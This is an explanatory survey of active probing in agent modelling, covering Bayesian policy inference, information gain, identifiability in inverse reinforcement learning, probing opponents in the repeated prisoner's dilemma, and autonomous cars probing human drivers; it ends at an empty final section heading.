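# Active probing: choosing actions to reveal another agent's policy

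## What active probing is, and when watching is not enough

Active probing means finding out how another agent behaves by acting on it, or on its surroundings, and observing the response. The agent might be a person, a robot, a trading program or an opponent in a game. Watching alone shows only how the agent behaves in situations that happen to come up, so a prober chooses actions that will draw informative responses. For example, a poker player might make a small bet on a poor hand to find out how easily the opponent folds.

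Active probing belongs to agent modelling, the study of how one agent can predict another. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goal. One of the oldest methods is fictitious play, from 1951, in which an agent assumes that its opponent will keep choosing each action as often as it has so far. Most later methods also learn by watching. Albrecht and Stone found that nearly every method in plan recognition, the branch that infers an agent's goals from its actions, assumed that the observer and the observed agent do not interact.

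The learner is an agent that tries to learn the behaviour of another agent, the target. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes; it can involve chance and can depend on everything that has happened so far. In passive observation, the learner learns from target behaviour that it did nothing to cause. A probing policy is a learner's policy that is trained or planned to elicit informative behaviour from the target. The usual baseline for a probing policy is random probing, in which the learner interacts with the target through unplanned actions. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell whether planning helped or whether any interaction would have worked as well.

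### Learning from behaviour

Imitation learning fits a policy that reproduces the actions seen in demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the target's actions from its observations. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the rewards that would explain the behaviour, usually assuming that the target acts more or less optimally. This is useful because a learner that knows the target's rewards can also work out what it will do in places where nobody has watched it.

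A learner may also start from a list of candidate policies and keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over them. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat each candidate as a black-box program that turns the history so far into action probabilities. After each of the target's actions, the learner updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the results to sum to one.

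Beliefs of this kind come from a broader model of decisions, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent never sees the full state of the world. It receives incomplete or noisy signals, keeps a belief about the state, and plans using that belief. Probing fits this model if the target's policy counts as part of the hidden state, since an action can then be valuable for both its reward and its effect on the belief. Albrecht and colleagues point out that a planner that looks far enough ahead needs no separate rule for exploring, because its estimate of an action's value already includes what the action may reveal. That holds only if the true policy is on the planner's list of candidates. The computation required also grows exponentially with how far ahead the planner looks, so a planner with a short horizon may still need to probe on purpose.

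### Two ways for watching to fail

Passive data can leave out situations that will matter later. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used a human expert's laps to train a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls. The expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake, so the controller's first error put it in a situation for which it had no examples. In a Super Mario game, their expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, and the imitator sometimes got stuck right against one.

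Small errors can therefore compound. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps when it runs on its own. With one error in a thousand and 100 steps, that bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors did not compound. More varied demonstrations would fix this, and a learner can sometimes produce the variety itself. In a grid world from *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), a passive learner only ever sees the target take one path, while a probing learner opens a new gap in the wall and sees the target take another.

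The other failure is a lack of identifiability, which means that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single out the right hypothesis. This happens when several hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation observed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a target in a walled grid that takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the target passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. The learner knows the target's move from every square but still cannot choose between these explanations. Moving the walls can distinguish them. If x is now at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, a target that values y goes to y.

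Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability and distinguish it from representational unidentifiability, which is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, changes no behaviour in any environment, so no experiment can detect the difference and no prediction depends on it.

They also measured how much a learner gains by choosing the mazes. Their simulated targets moved through 10-by-10 grids where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and the error was the largest gap between the true and inferred value of any square. With a single maze, the lowest error across many mazes and settings was above 5. With 25 mazes drawn at random, the error fell to 0.97 using the better of two ways of drawing them. A learner that picked each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible reached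 0.27 after 25 mazes, and needed only 16 to match the random draw. Most of the improvement over a single maze thus came from variety, which a passive learner could also have had if someone else had happened to change the mazes. Choosing still helped, because the error seemed to level off with random mazes but not with chosen ones.

The same problem arises when another player's policy stays fixed. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that data from one fixed pair of policies can be insufficient no matter how many samples there are.

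### What a probe is worth

Suppose a learner has two candidates for the target's policy, A and B, and gives each a probability of 0.5. In the state that arises without the learner's intervention, A gives each action the same probability as B does. Whatever the target does there, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same number, and rescaling returns both to 0.5, however many times the learner observes the target in that state.

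The learner also has an action that leads to a different state. There, A goes left with probability 0.9 and B goes left with probability 0.2. If the target goes left,

P(A | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If it does anything else,

P(A | not left) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11.

Either way the learner now has a favourite. To compare probes before trying them, it needs a single number for each, and the common choice is the information gain: the expected fall in the entropy of the belief after an observation. Entropy measures how undecided a belief b is,

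H(b) = −Σ b(i) log₂ b(i),

where the sum runs over the candidates i. It is 1 bit for an even split between two candidates and 0 for certainty. The information gain of a probe u is

IG(u) = H(b) − Σ P(o | b, u) H(b after o),

where the sum runs over the possible responses o. In the example the target goes left with probability 0.55, which leaves an entropy of 0.68 bits, and does something else with probability 0.45, which leaves 0.50 bits. The expected remainder is 0.60 bits, so the probe is worth about 0.40 bits. Watching the original state is worth zero.

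The expected information depends heavily on which state the learner creates. In a third state, where A goes left with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, the same calculation gives about 0.014 bits, less than a twentieth as much. This is a reason to plan probes rather than choose them at random, since a random prober may spend most of its time in states like the third. Repetition also helps if the learner can set up the more informative state again and the target's choices there are independent. Three lefts in a row in that state would raise the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.99.

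Information gain only measures doubt among the listed candidates. If the target is neither A nor B, the learner can still become very sure of one of them, because, as Albrecht and Stone note, such beliefs rank the candidates against each other and cannot show that any is correct. A bit of information also has no fixed value in reward. If the learner would act the same way against A and B, finding out which one it faces does not increase its reward.

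### Between watching and asking

A learner that could ask the target what it would do in any state would have little need to probe. Some methods come close to this. The best known is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced to stop the kart from falling off the track. The learner first clones the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the cloned policy, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches, including those its mistakes lead to, with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats. After 15 rounds, with one lap of new data per round, the kart no longer fell off.

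DAgger works because the expert labels states that it would never have visited itself. Labeling takes the expert a lot of effort, so later methods limit how many labels they request. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), for instance, describes a learner that requests labels only for states unlike those already in its data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes these methods, which now include robots that ask for help and humans who take over the controls, as different trade-offs among coverage, safety and the expert's effort.

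A prober has no such expert. It can only create a situation and see what the target does. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) place their learners between a fixed set of recordings and free queries. The learners must reconstruct a hidden game-playing program. They can write opponents for it to play against, but they cannot put the program into a state of their choosing. If an interesting state arises only when the target cooperates, the learner may never see it.

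Amin and Singh also analyse a learner without this restriction, which can decide where every action in the target's environment leads. That learner can offer the target a choice between two states and see which it prefers. By running many such comparisons at once, it finds the best and worst states in a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. It then offers the target a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the target is close to indifferent. This determines every reward to any desired accuracy, up to the harmless rescaling. Amin and Singh call such power unrealistic.

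Probing also differs from influencing, although one action can do both. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyses a leader facing a follower that is still learning which of its actions have high payoffs. The follower tends to choose actions that have had high average payoffs or that it has seldom tried, and the leader gives it misleading experience early on to exploit the resulting habits later. In the main theorem, the leader already knows both players' payoffs and can see the follower's running averages, so it has almost nothing left to learn and acts to change the follower's behaviour. As a rough test, an action taken only to probe would not be worth taking if the acting agent could not see the response, whereas one taken to influence would still be.

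### Costs, and when passive data are enough

A learner that probes gives up reward by not taking the action that looks best at the moment. Whether the probe is worthwhile depends on how long the interaction will last. A probe that loses 2 points and improves later play by 0.1 points a round needs more than 20 further rounds to produce a net gain. Probing may also be dangerous in a way that querying a database is not. Albrecht and Stone compare it with experimental design, where the resources a query needs and its possible outcomes are usually known beforehand, while the long-run harm from provoking another agent usually is not.

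A probe can also alter what it was meant to measure. In a small example from Albrecht and colleagues, the target cooperates for as long as the learner does. After the learner defects, the target switches to permanent defection with a probability of 0.1 under one candidate model and 0.5 under the other. The candidates predict the same behaviour while both sides cooperate, so the learner can only tell them apart by defecting. Starting from even odds, an unpunished defection raises the belief in the milder candidate to 0.64. A punished defection raises the belief in the harsher one to 0.83, but the target then defects whatever the learner does, as both candidates predict, so later probes add no information. The learner has then lost all future cooperation and is still uncertain which candidate is correct.

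In this example, a learner that plans to keep cooperating doesn't need to probe, because it already predicts every move correctly. Albrecht and colleagues prove a more general result. If the target's policy is on the learner's list of candidates, has a positive prior probability and does not change during the interaction, the learner's predictions of actual play eventually become accurate, even if it never discovers which candidate it faces. Knowing this starts to matter only when the learner considers doing something new.

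Passive data can also suffice when they are varied enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for targets whose choices are somewhat random, in a specific mathematical sense, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments recover the reward up to a constant. Nobody has to choose those environments with the target in mind. The theoretical case against plain cloning has also weakened since DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the data needed to clone a deterministic expert whose rule stays the same over time grow only in proportion to the length of the task, if the loss function is suitable and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. Only interactive methods had seemed to achieve this, and they cannot do better without further assumptions.

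The theorem requires the learner's class of policies to contain the expert's. The kart's controller was a linear function of the pixels in a small image, and the class of such functions is very unlikely to have contained a human driver's policy, so the kart's falls don't contradict the theorem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that online queries help when the expert's feedback is unreliable, because the learner can avoid copying whole demonstrations that went wrong. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) reports that extra rounds of expert queries bring diminishing returns, probably because the data by then cover the states that matter. Rahmani and colleagues see something similar with probing. Their passive learners, which watch the target against 20 sampled opponents in every round, are already competitive.

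## Testing an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points in any single round, whatever the other player does. But when the same players meet round after round, the best choice depends on how the opponent reacts to earlier moves, which the learner has to find out while playing.

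*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) treats the opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the learner's move determines which state comes next. An unconditional cooperator needs only one state. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move, needs two. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever, also needs two.

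Their learner infers an automaton that would have produced the opponent's moves, given the record of both players' play, then computes the best response to it. The computation is manageable because play against a finite automaton eventually settles into a repeating cycle. As Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) point out in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, the learner only has to compare cycles that pass through each state at most once. Tit for tat has three such cycles. Steady cooperation earns the learner 3 points a round, alternating between the two moves earns 2.5, and steady defection earns 1.

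The inferred automaton may still be wrong about how the opponent would respond to moves the learner has not tried. Suppose a learner and a tit-for-tat player have fallen into mutual defection. The opponent's recent moves fit a player that always defects, and the best response to such a player is to defect. The learner therefore keeps defecting, tit for tat keeps copying it, and the learner never sees evidence that its model is wrong.

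### Planning a test by looking ahead

A model-based learner that does not explore sees only the opponent's replies to what it currently believes is the best response, so its data can cover very little of the opponent's behavior. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, added exploration to such a learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the exploring learner outperformed non-adaptive agents and reinforcement-learning agents. It also performed significantly better than the same learner without exploration.

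The next question was which moves to explore. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, replaced the single inferred automaton with a belief over several. They valued each action for its long-run contribution both to expected reward and to knowledge of the opponent. A calculation of this kind runs as follows:

1. The learner collects automata that fit the opponent's moves so far and gives each a probability.
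2. For each move it could make, it works out how every automaton would reply. These automata involve no chance, so a reply that an automaton did not predict rules it out.
3. For each possible reply, the learner updates its belief and works out its own best continuation, which may include more tests.
4. It averages the total reward over the automata, weighted by their probabilities, and makes the move with the highest average.

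The learner repeats the calculation after each reply.

Suppose the learner stuck in mutual defection assigns a probability of 0.8 to an opponent that always defects and 0.2 to one that plays tit for tat. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round, so a point in every round from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points today. Defecting forever is therefore worth 10 against either opponent. The learner could instead test the opponent by cooperating once, then defecting again in the next round, when it sees the response. If the opponent always defects, the test yields 9, one point less than defecting forever. If the opponent plays tit for tat, it cooperates in that next round, and the learner can then restore mutual cooperation, for a total of about 26.4. The average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 26.4 ≈ 12.5, which is more than 10, so the test is worth making even though it will probably fail.

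Carmel and Markovitch's algorithm efficiently finds a nearly optimal plan of this kind, and it outperformed other exploration methods in their experiments. This is stronger evidence for planned probing than the 1997 comparison with a learner that did not explore, because here the rival learners explored too. They also published a journal article on the subject, *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999).

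### A test that cannot be undone

Suppose that both players have cooperated from the start. The record is the same whether the opponent is an unconditional cooperator or a grim-trigger player. The smallest automaton that fits this record is the unconditional cooperator, and the best response to it is to defect. A learner that held only this model would defect at once, without accounting for possible retaliation.

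A learner that considers both possibilities can compare the outcomes. With the same payoffs and discount as before, cooperating for ever is worth 3 × 10 = 30 against either opponent. Defecting for ever is worth 5 × 10 = 50 against the cooperator. Against grim trigger it brings 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If p is the probability of the cooperator, a defection pays when

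50p + 14(1 − p) > 30,

which means when p is greater than 4/9. Waiting does not help, because cooperative rounds leave p where it was.

A probe can thus destroy the relationship it was meant to test, and information gain doesn't account for this. At p = 0.4, a defection would yield 0.97 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a test of two candidates, but would lower the expected reward from 30 to 28.4.

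Knowing the opponent's type in advance would help much more than testing for it. If the two types are equally likely, a learner that knew the type would defect against the cooperator and cooperate with grim trigger, for an average of 40. A learner that has to defect to find out averages 32, only 2 more than if it never tested. After the first defection, the best course against either opponent is to keep defecting, so the learner gains nothing from seeing the reply and is in effect betting on the opponent's type.

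A longer future makes the probe less attractive. With a discount factor of γ, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(2γ), provided γ is at least 0.5. The threshold rises from about 0.17 when γ is 0.6 to 0.495 when γ is 0.99. A longer interaction gives more time to make up for a probe that causes only a temporary loss, but here it also means that more cooperation is lost if the probe ends cooperation.

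Random probing fares badly against grim trigger for the same reason. A learner that defects by chance in 5% of rounds has a 92% probability of setting off the punishment within 50 rounds. Passive observation could settle the question safely if the data included even one instance of the opponent's reply to someone else's defection. Probing can help in this example only because the passive learner has seen nothing but mutual cooperation.

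### Opponents that forgive

The result of probing with a defection depends largely on whether the opponent will cooperate again afterwards. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which entrants submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and one program in the second tournament, TESTER, opened with a probe. The version in the Axelrod software library defects on the first move. Until the opponent retaliates, it defects whenever it has cooperated in more than half of the rounds so far, which means every other round from the fourth onwards. If the opponent retaliates, it cooperates once as an apology and plays tit for tat from then on.

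With the payoffs and discount used above, the three plans are worth:

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | TESTER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 50 | 39.7 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 14 | 29.3 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 12.3 |

Against tit for tat, TESTER scores only 0.7 points less than steady cooperation would, because its apology restores cooperation. If the only possible opponents are tit for tat and the unconditional cooperator, TESTER does better than steady cooperation when the cooperator's probability exceeds about 7%. Against grim trigger, the apology lowers TESTER's score further, because TESTER cooperates twice with an opponent that is already defecting. Tit for tat and grim trigger first retaliate in the same way, so the learner has to decide whether to apologise before it knows whether an apology can restore cooperation.

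### Starting again with the next opponent

Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, show that no learner can play optimally against both the unconditional cooperator and grim trigger within one unbroken match, because it has to defect to tell them apart. They then consider a learner that meets many opponents from one population, all using the same or similar strategies. An auctioneer who sells one item after another to a pool of bidders is in roughly this position. Each new opponent starts with a clean history, while the learner keeps what it learned from the last one.

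Testing is much more attractive when the learner will meet several opponents of the same type. If there are N opponents, all unconditional cooperators or all grim-trigger players, and each match counts equally, a test in the first match gains 20 points in every match against cooperators. Against grim-trigger players it loses 16 points once, and the learner cooperates with all the later opponents. Testing therefore raises the learner's expected total score when p, the probability that the opponents are cooperators, is greater than 4/(4 + 5N). This threshold is the earlier 4/9 with one opponent, but about 0.07 with ten. The first opponent's reply is also useful here, because it determines how the learner treats the next opponent.

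The calculation requires all the opponents to be of the same type. If each were independently a cooperator or a grim-trigger player, in known proportions, the first opponent's reply would give no information about the second, and the threshold would stay at 4/9 in every match. A learner also can't start afresh with a new opponent who has heard how it treated the previous one.

Chakraborty and Stone also built a learner for opponents whose moves depend only on the last k rounds. For k = 3 there are 64 possible histories, since each round has four possible outcomes. If the opponent's rule involves no chance, the learner needs to see its move only once after each history. For histories it has not yet seen, the learner assumes that the opponent will make whichever move is best for the learner. This assumption leads it to unexplored histories, where it observes the opponent's move and replaces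 the assumption with it. Chakraborty and Stone prove that the learner eventually plays optimally if it can always get from any history to any other.

The learner played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. One opponent cooperated only if the learner had cooperated in all of the last three rounds. After about 55 rounds, the learner settled on steady cooperation, which earned it 3 a round. A more lenient opponent required only one cooperative move in the last three. Within about 10 rounds, the learner found that it could earn an average of 3.67 by repeatedly defecting twice and then cooperating once. A learner that had cooperated from the start would not have discovered this pattern.

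Both of these opponents forgive, so the learner can safely be optimistic. An optimistic learner would also defect against grim trigger, however likely it thinks that opponent is, because it assumes that the unexplored histories after a defection are rewarding. A learner that uses Carmel and Markovitch's kind of lookahead can avoid this test if it believes strongly enough that it is facing grim trigger.

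In a further experiment, Chakraborty and Stone had the learner play 20 opponents in a row for 100 rounds each. It spent the first 20 rounds with each opponent building a model, matched this to the models it had stored from earlier opponents, and used the combined knowledge in the other 80. The opponents were the strict and the lenient player, plus two algorithms that gradually adjust their own play towards higher payoffs. The learner earned more on average than any of these four strategies would have earned in its place. The experiment does not isolate the gain from probing, because none of the four was a passive learner. It also does not test the case in which a restart matters most, because none of the opponents retaliated permanently. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) later described an algorithm that, with high probability,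 plays close to optimally against opponents with limited memory.

### How hard an automaton is to learn

Even if an opponent always offers a way back to cooperation, the learner may take a very long time to find it. Mor and colleagues prove that learning an opponent's automaton can take time that grows exponentially with its number of states. Their difficult opponent has a cycle of states that gives both players reasonable payoffs, and a chain of punishment states that the learner enters after any wrong move. The way out of the chain is a randomly chosen sequence of cooperations and defections. If the cycle and the chain have ten states each, a new learner has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through the cycle without a mistake. After a mistake, it has 1,024 possible sequences to search for the way out. With twenty states each, both numbers exceed a million.

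Mor and colleagues consider only automata in which some sequence of moves leads from any state to any other, partly to exclude what they call "infinitely vengeful" strategies such as grim trigger. Their result therefore concerns how long it takes to find moves that return the opponent to an earlier state, when such moves exist. Extra time would not help against grim trigger, because no moves restore cooperation after a defection.

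Mor and colleagues also identify a class of opponents that are much easier to learn. These are the simplest automata that can secure a given pair of average payoffs, and the learner can leave their punishment states by cooperating for long enough. There are fewer than 24Q³ such automata with Q states, so the learner can list them all and rule out the wrong ones in a reasonable time. For some of these opponents, they give an explicit probing policy. The learner tries longer and longer runs of cooperation before defecting, until a defection goes unpunished. It then counts how many times in a row it can defect safely, and repeats the pattern it has found.

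The lock is a deliberately constructed worst case. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) shows that when the outputs at an automaton's states are assigned at random, a learner can typically identify the automaton efficiently from its responses to random inputs. Random probing may therefore be enough to learn many automata, although a learner that moves at random ignores the payoffs it gives up in a game.

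Research on inferring automata has often let the learner do things that players in a repeated game cannot. According to *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, E. Mark Gold's 1972 work assumed that the experimenter could reset the machine to its initial state. With a reset, the learner can easily identify grim trigger by defecting, noting the reply and starting again. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (2026) gives language-model agents a similar advantage, letting them ask whether a hidden automaton accepts any input sequence they choose and check a complete guess at its structure. The agents sometimes succeed at nontrivial cases but are far less reliable and efficient than classic automata-learning algorithms.

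## Robots that probe people to learn how they behave

A driver who wants to change lanes has a few seconds to find out whether the person in the next lane will make room. The driver can edge towards that lane and see whether the other car slows down. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for planning such tests and applies it to a simulated autonomous car. Unlike in a repeated game, a badly chosen probe here could cause a crash.

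Sadigh and colleagues' car must work out whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. It can measure the position, heading and speed of both vehicles, but it cannot observe attention directly. They call this hidden variable the driver's internal state, φ, and assume it stays fixed during the encounter. In other applications, φ could stand for a person's goal or preferences.

### Paying a robot for information

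The car faces a POMDP in which φ is the hidden part of the state. Solving it exactly is intractable for a car with continuous steering and acceleration. Most earlier approximations estimated φ from whatever the person happened to do, then planned with the current estimate. A robot that plans this way has no reason to probe. Sadigh and colleagues supplied a reason by making information part of the reward. At each step the car receives

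r = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal,

where H(b_t) is the entropy of its belief before the driver's latest action and H(b_{t+1}) is the entropy afterwards. The term r_goal covers ordinary driving, including collision avoidance, and the weight λ sets how much that counts against information. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment.

When the car adds up the information terms over a plan of N steps, the intermediate entropies cancel, which leaves H(b_0) − H(b_N). Individual steps therefore need not be informative, and the car can spend a moment getting into position if the driver's eventual reaction will reduce the car's uncertainty.

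To predict that reaction, the car needs a model of the driver for each value of φ. Sadigh and colleagues first used inverse reinforcement learning on data from people driving in a simulator to learn a general reward function, with terms for staying in lane, keeping up speed and avoiding other vehicles. They then set the collision-avoidance weights by hand, high for the attentive driver and lower for the distracted one.

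The car uses this model in two ways. When it compares plans, it assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do and responds in the way that maximises the driver's own reward. When it updates its belief, it treats the driver as a noisy reward maximiser, for whom worse actions are exponentially less likely:

P(u_H | x, u_R, φ) ∝ exp(R_φ(x, u_R, u_H)).

Here x is the physical state, u_R the robot's action, u_H the human's action and R_φ the reward function of a driver with internal state φ. The car uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule.

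Suppose that, after a nudge, an attentive driver values slowing down 2 units more than carrying on, while a distracted driver values it only 0.2 units more. If these are the only two actions, the attentive driver slows down with probability e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88 and the distracted driver with probability 0.55. If the driver slows down, the car's belief that the driver is attentive rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If the car had stayed in its lane, neither driver would have had anything to avoid, and the belief would have stayed at 0.5.

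The car looks for the best sequence of steering and acceleration over a short horizon. It improves a candidate plan by calculating how a small change in its actions would alter the driver's best response, and how that response would alter the car's belief. It then carries out only the first action, observes the driver, updates its belief and plans again. This repeated planning, called model predictive control, makes the problem manageable. Sadigh and colleagues claim only that it gives better estimates of φ, not that it solves the full POMDP better than other methods.

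Information gain is still a common planning reward for autonomous cars. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) uses it to learn another driver's preferences during lane changes. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) seeks actions that reduce the expected entropy of its beliefs about drivers' intentions and movements.

### Nudging, braking and inching forward

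Sadigh and colleagues compared the planner with a passive car in three situations. The passive car updated its belief in the same way but received no reward for gaining information.

| Situation | Passive car | Probing car | Attentive driver's reaction to the probe | Distracted driver's reaction to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, driver in the next lane | Stays in its own lane | Nudges into the driver's lane | Slows down or speeds up to keep clear | Keeps the same speed and gets closer |
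| Highway, driver behind | Drives straight on | Brakes | Slows down and keeps a distance | Has trouble keeping a safe distance |
| Intersection | Stays where it is | Inches forward | Slows down | Does not slow down |

These manoeuvres emerged from the optimisation rather than being programmed in, because they lead to situations in which the two driver models predict very different actions. In simulations where the driver followed one of the models exactly, the probing car's belief about the driver was more accurate than the passive car's in every situation. The passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, or the reverse.

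### Eight drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues then replaced the simulated drivers with eight people aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years of driving experience. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a two-dimensional simulator. Each person drove both attentively and while distracted, with both a probing and a passive car, and the order of the four combinations was counterbalanced. They watched the road and tried to avoid collisions when attentive, and played a game on a mobile phone when distracted.

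The outcome was the probability that the car assigned to "attentive" during a drive, which averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Both averages combine the probing and passive drives, so they do not measure what probing added. The evidence for probing is an interaction effect. Compared with the passive car, the probing car gave "attentive" a higher probability when the driver was attentive and a lower one when the driver was distracted. Sadigh and colleagues plot this gain over time but do not give an average for it.

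The test statistics are surprisingly large. An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over, and the study reports 3,080 for attentive against distracted drivers and 1,445 for the interaction. If each person had contributed one average per condition, an F of 3,080 would make the difference between 0.66 and 0.34 almost twenty times its standard deviation across the eight drivers. That standard deviation would be about 0.016, which is implausibly small for people playing phone games while driving.

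More probably, the analysis counted every time step as a separate observation, which would fit its use of time as a covariate. But the car computes each belief from the previous one, so successive time steps are far from independent, and the reported p-values below 0.0001 are likely much too small. The effect may well be real, since the curves show better results with probing in all three situations. If all eight drivers' averages were also better with probing, even a simple sign test would give p = 0.008.

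The two driver models differ in how strongly the driver avoids other cars, but the passive car kept out of the way, so its data contained almost nothing that could distinguish them. A passive car that had watched the same driver react to someone else merging might have done much better. The study also did not test random probing, such as a car that braked or nudged at random moments, so it does not show how much the planning contributed.

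### What knowing a driver is worth

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate belief about a driver is not an end in itself. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) studied how much better a car could drive if it had one. Their simulated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway quickly, without making anyone brake hard. A planner that knew every driver's parameters set the upper limit on performance, and a baseline planner treated all drivers as average. When both planners caused one hard braking for every two trips, the fully informed one reached its lane 9 seconds sooner, in half the baseline's time.

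The car's share of this gain depended on what it could learn from ordinary traffic. The simulated drivers spent most of their time near their preferred speeds, so the car could easily learn those speeds but had trouble learning how the drivers would react to it. When reactions were unrelated to preferred speed, a planner that used its whole belief and anticipated future observations closed about half the gap to the informed planner. A planner that relied on its single most likely guess did little better than the baseline. When one trait, aggressiveness, determined all of a driver's parameters, both planners closed the gap completely, because the car could infer the other parameters from the preferred speed.

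The need for probing therefore depends partly on the population of drivers. Watching drivers' speed may be enough if fast drivers are also reliably pushy, but if the two traits vary independently, a car has to see how drivers react to something. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) extended the 2016 work by analysing how active estimation affects the car's actual driving reward. They found that probing improved efficiency as well as estimates, and they also used probing to infer drivers' intentions.

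### A driver stuck behind the robot

Even a driver's preferred speed is hard to learn when the observing car is blocking the driver. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s but was following an autonomous car travelling at 20 m/s. A driver stuck behind that car ends up at about 20 m/s whether they prefer 20 or 25, so the two preferences are hard to tell apart.

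The autonomous car began with 30 equally likely candidate speeds and alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing. After 50 seconds, its most likely candidate was 23.56 m/s. A passive car settled on 19.86 m/s, almost exactly its own speed. Neighbouring candidates were apparently about 1.2 m/s apart, so the probing car's estimate was one candidate away from the best available one, and the passive car's was four away.

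Wang and colleagues replaced information gain, the fall in entropy, with a reward for how far the car's belief moves. They measure this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions with their average. The two rewards differ most when a probe overturns a confident belief. If a belief moves from 90% in favour of A to 90% in favour of B, its entropy doesn't change, so the information gain is zero, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1. The experiments compare the new reward only with passive observation, so they don't show whether it works better than information gain.

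In a second simulation, the car had to learn how much space a driver wanted in front at about 20 m/s. After 70 seconds, the car estimated 48 m when it probed and 109 m when it watched. Wang and colleagues compare these estimates with an average of 42 m from real highway data. The formula that controlled their simulated driver gives a desired gap of 32 m at a steady 20 m/s, so both estimates were too high, but probing came much closer.

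The better estimates changed what the car did next. In the first simulation, the car would help a driver into the faster lane only if it estimated the driver's preferred speed at above 23 m/s. The probing car helped the driver, whose speed rose by 20%, while the passive car would never have done so. In the second, the car opened a gap for the driver in the neighbouring lane. The more accurate estimate reduced total accelerating and braking by 40% for the autonomous car, 14% for the driver and 38% for the surrounding traffic.

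No people took part, and Wang and colleagues report one set of driver parameters for each simulation. However, their test is somewhat harder than the simulations of Sadigh and colleagues because the simulated driver followed a standard car-following formula, while the autonomous car used a different, reward-based model to interpret the driver's actions.

### Probing a crowd

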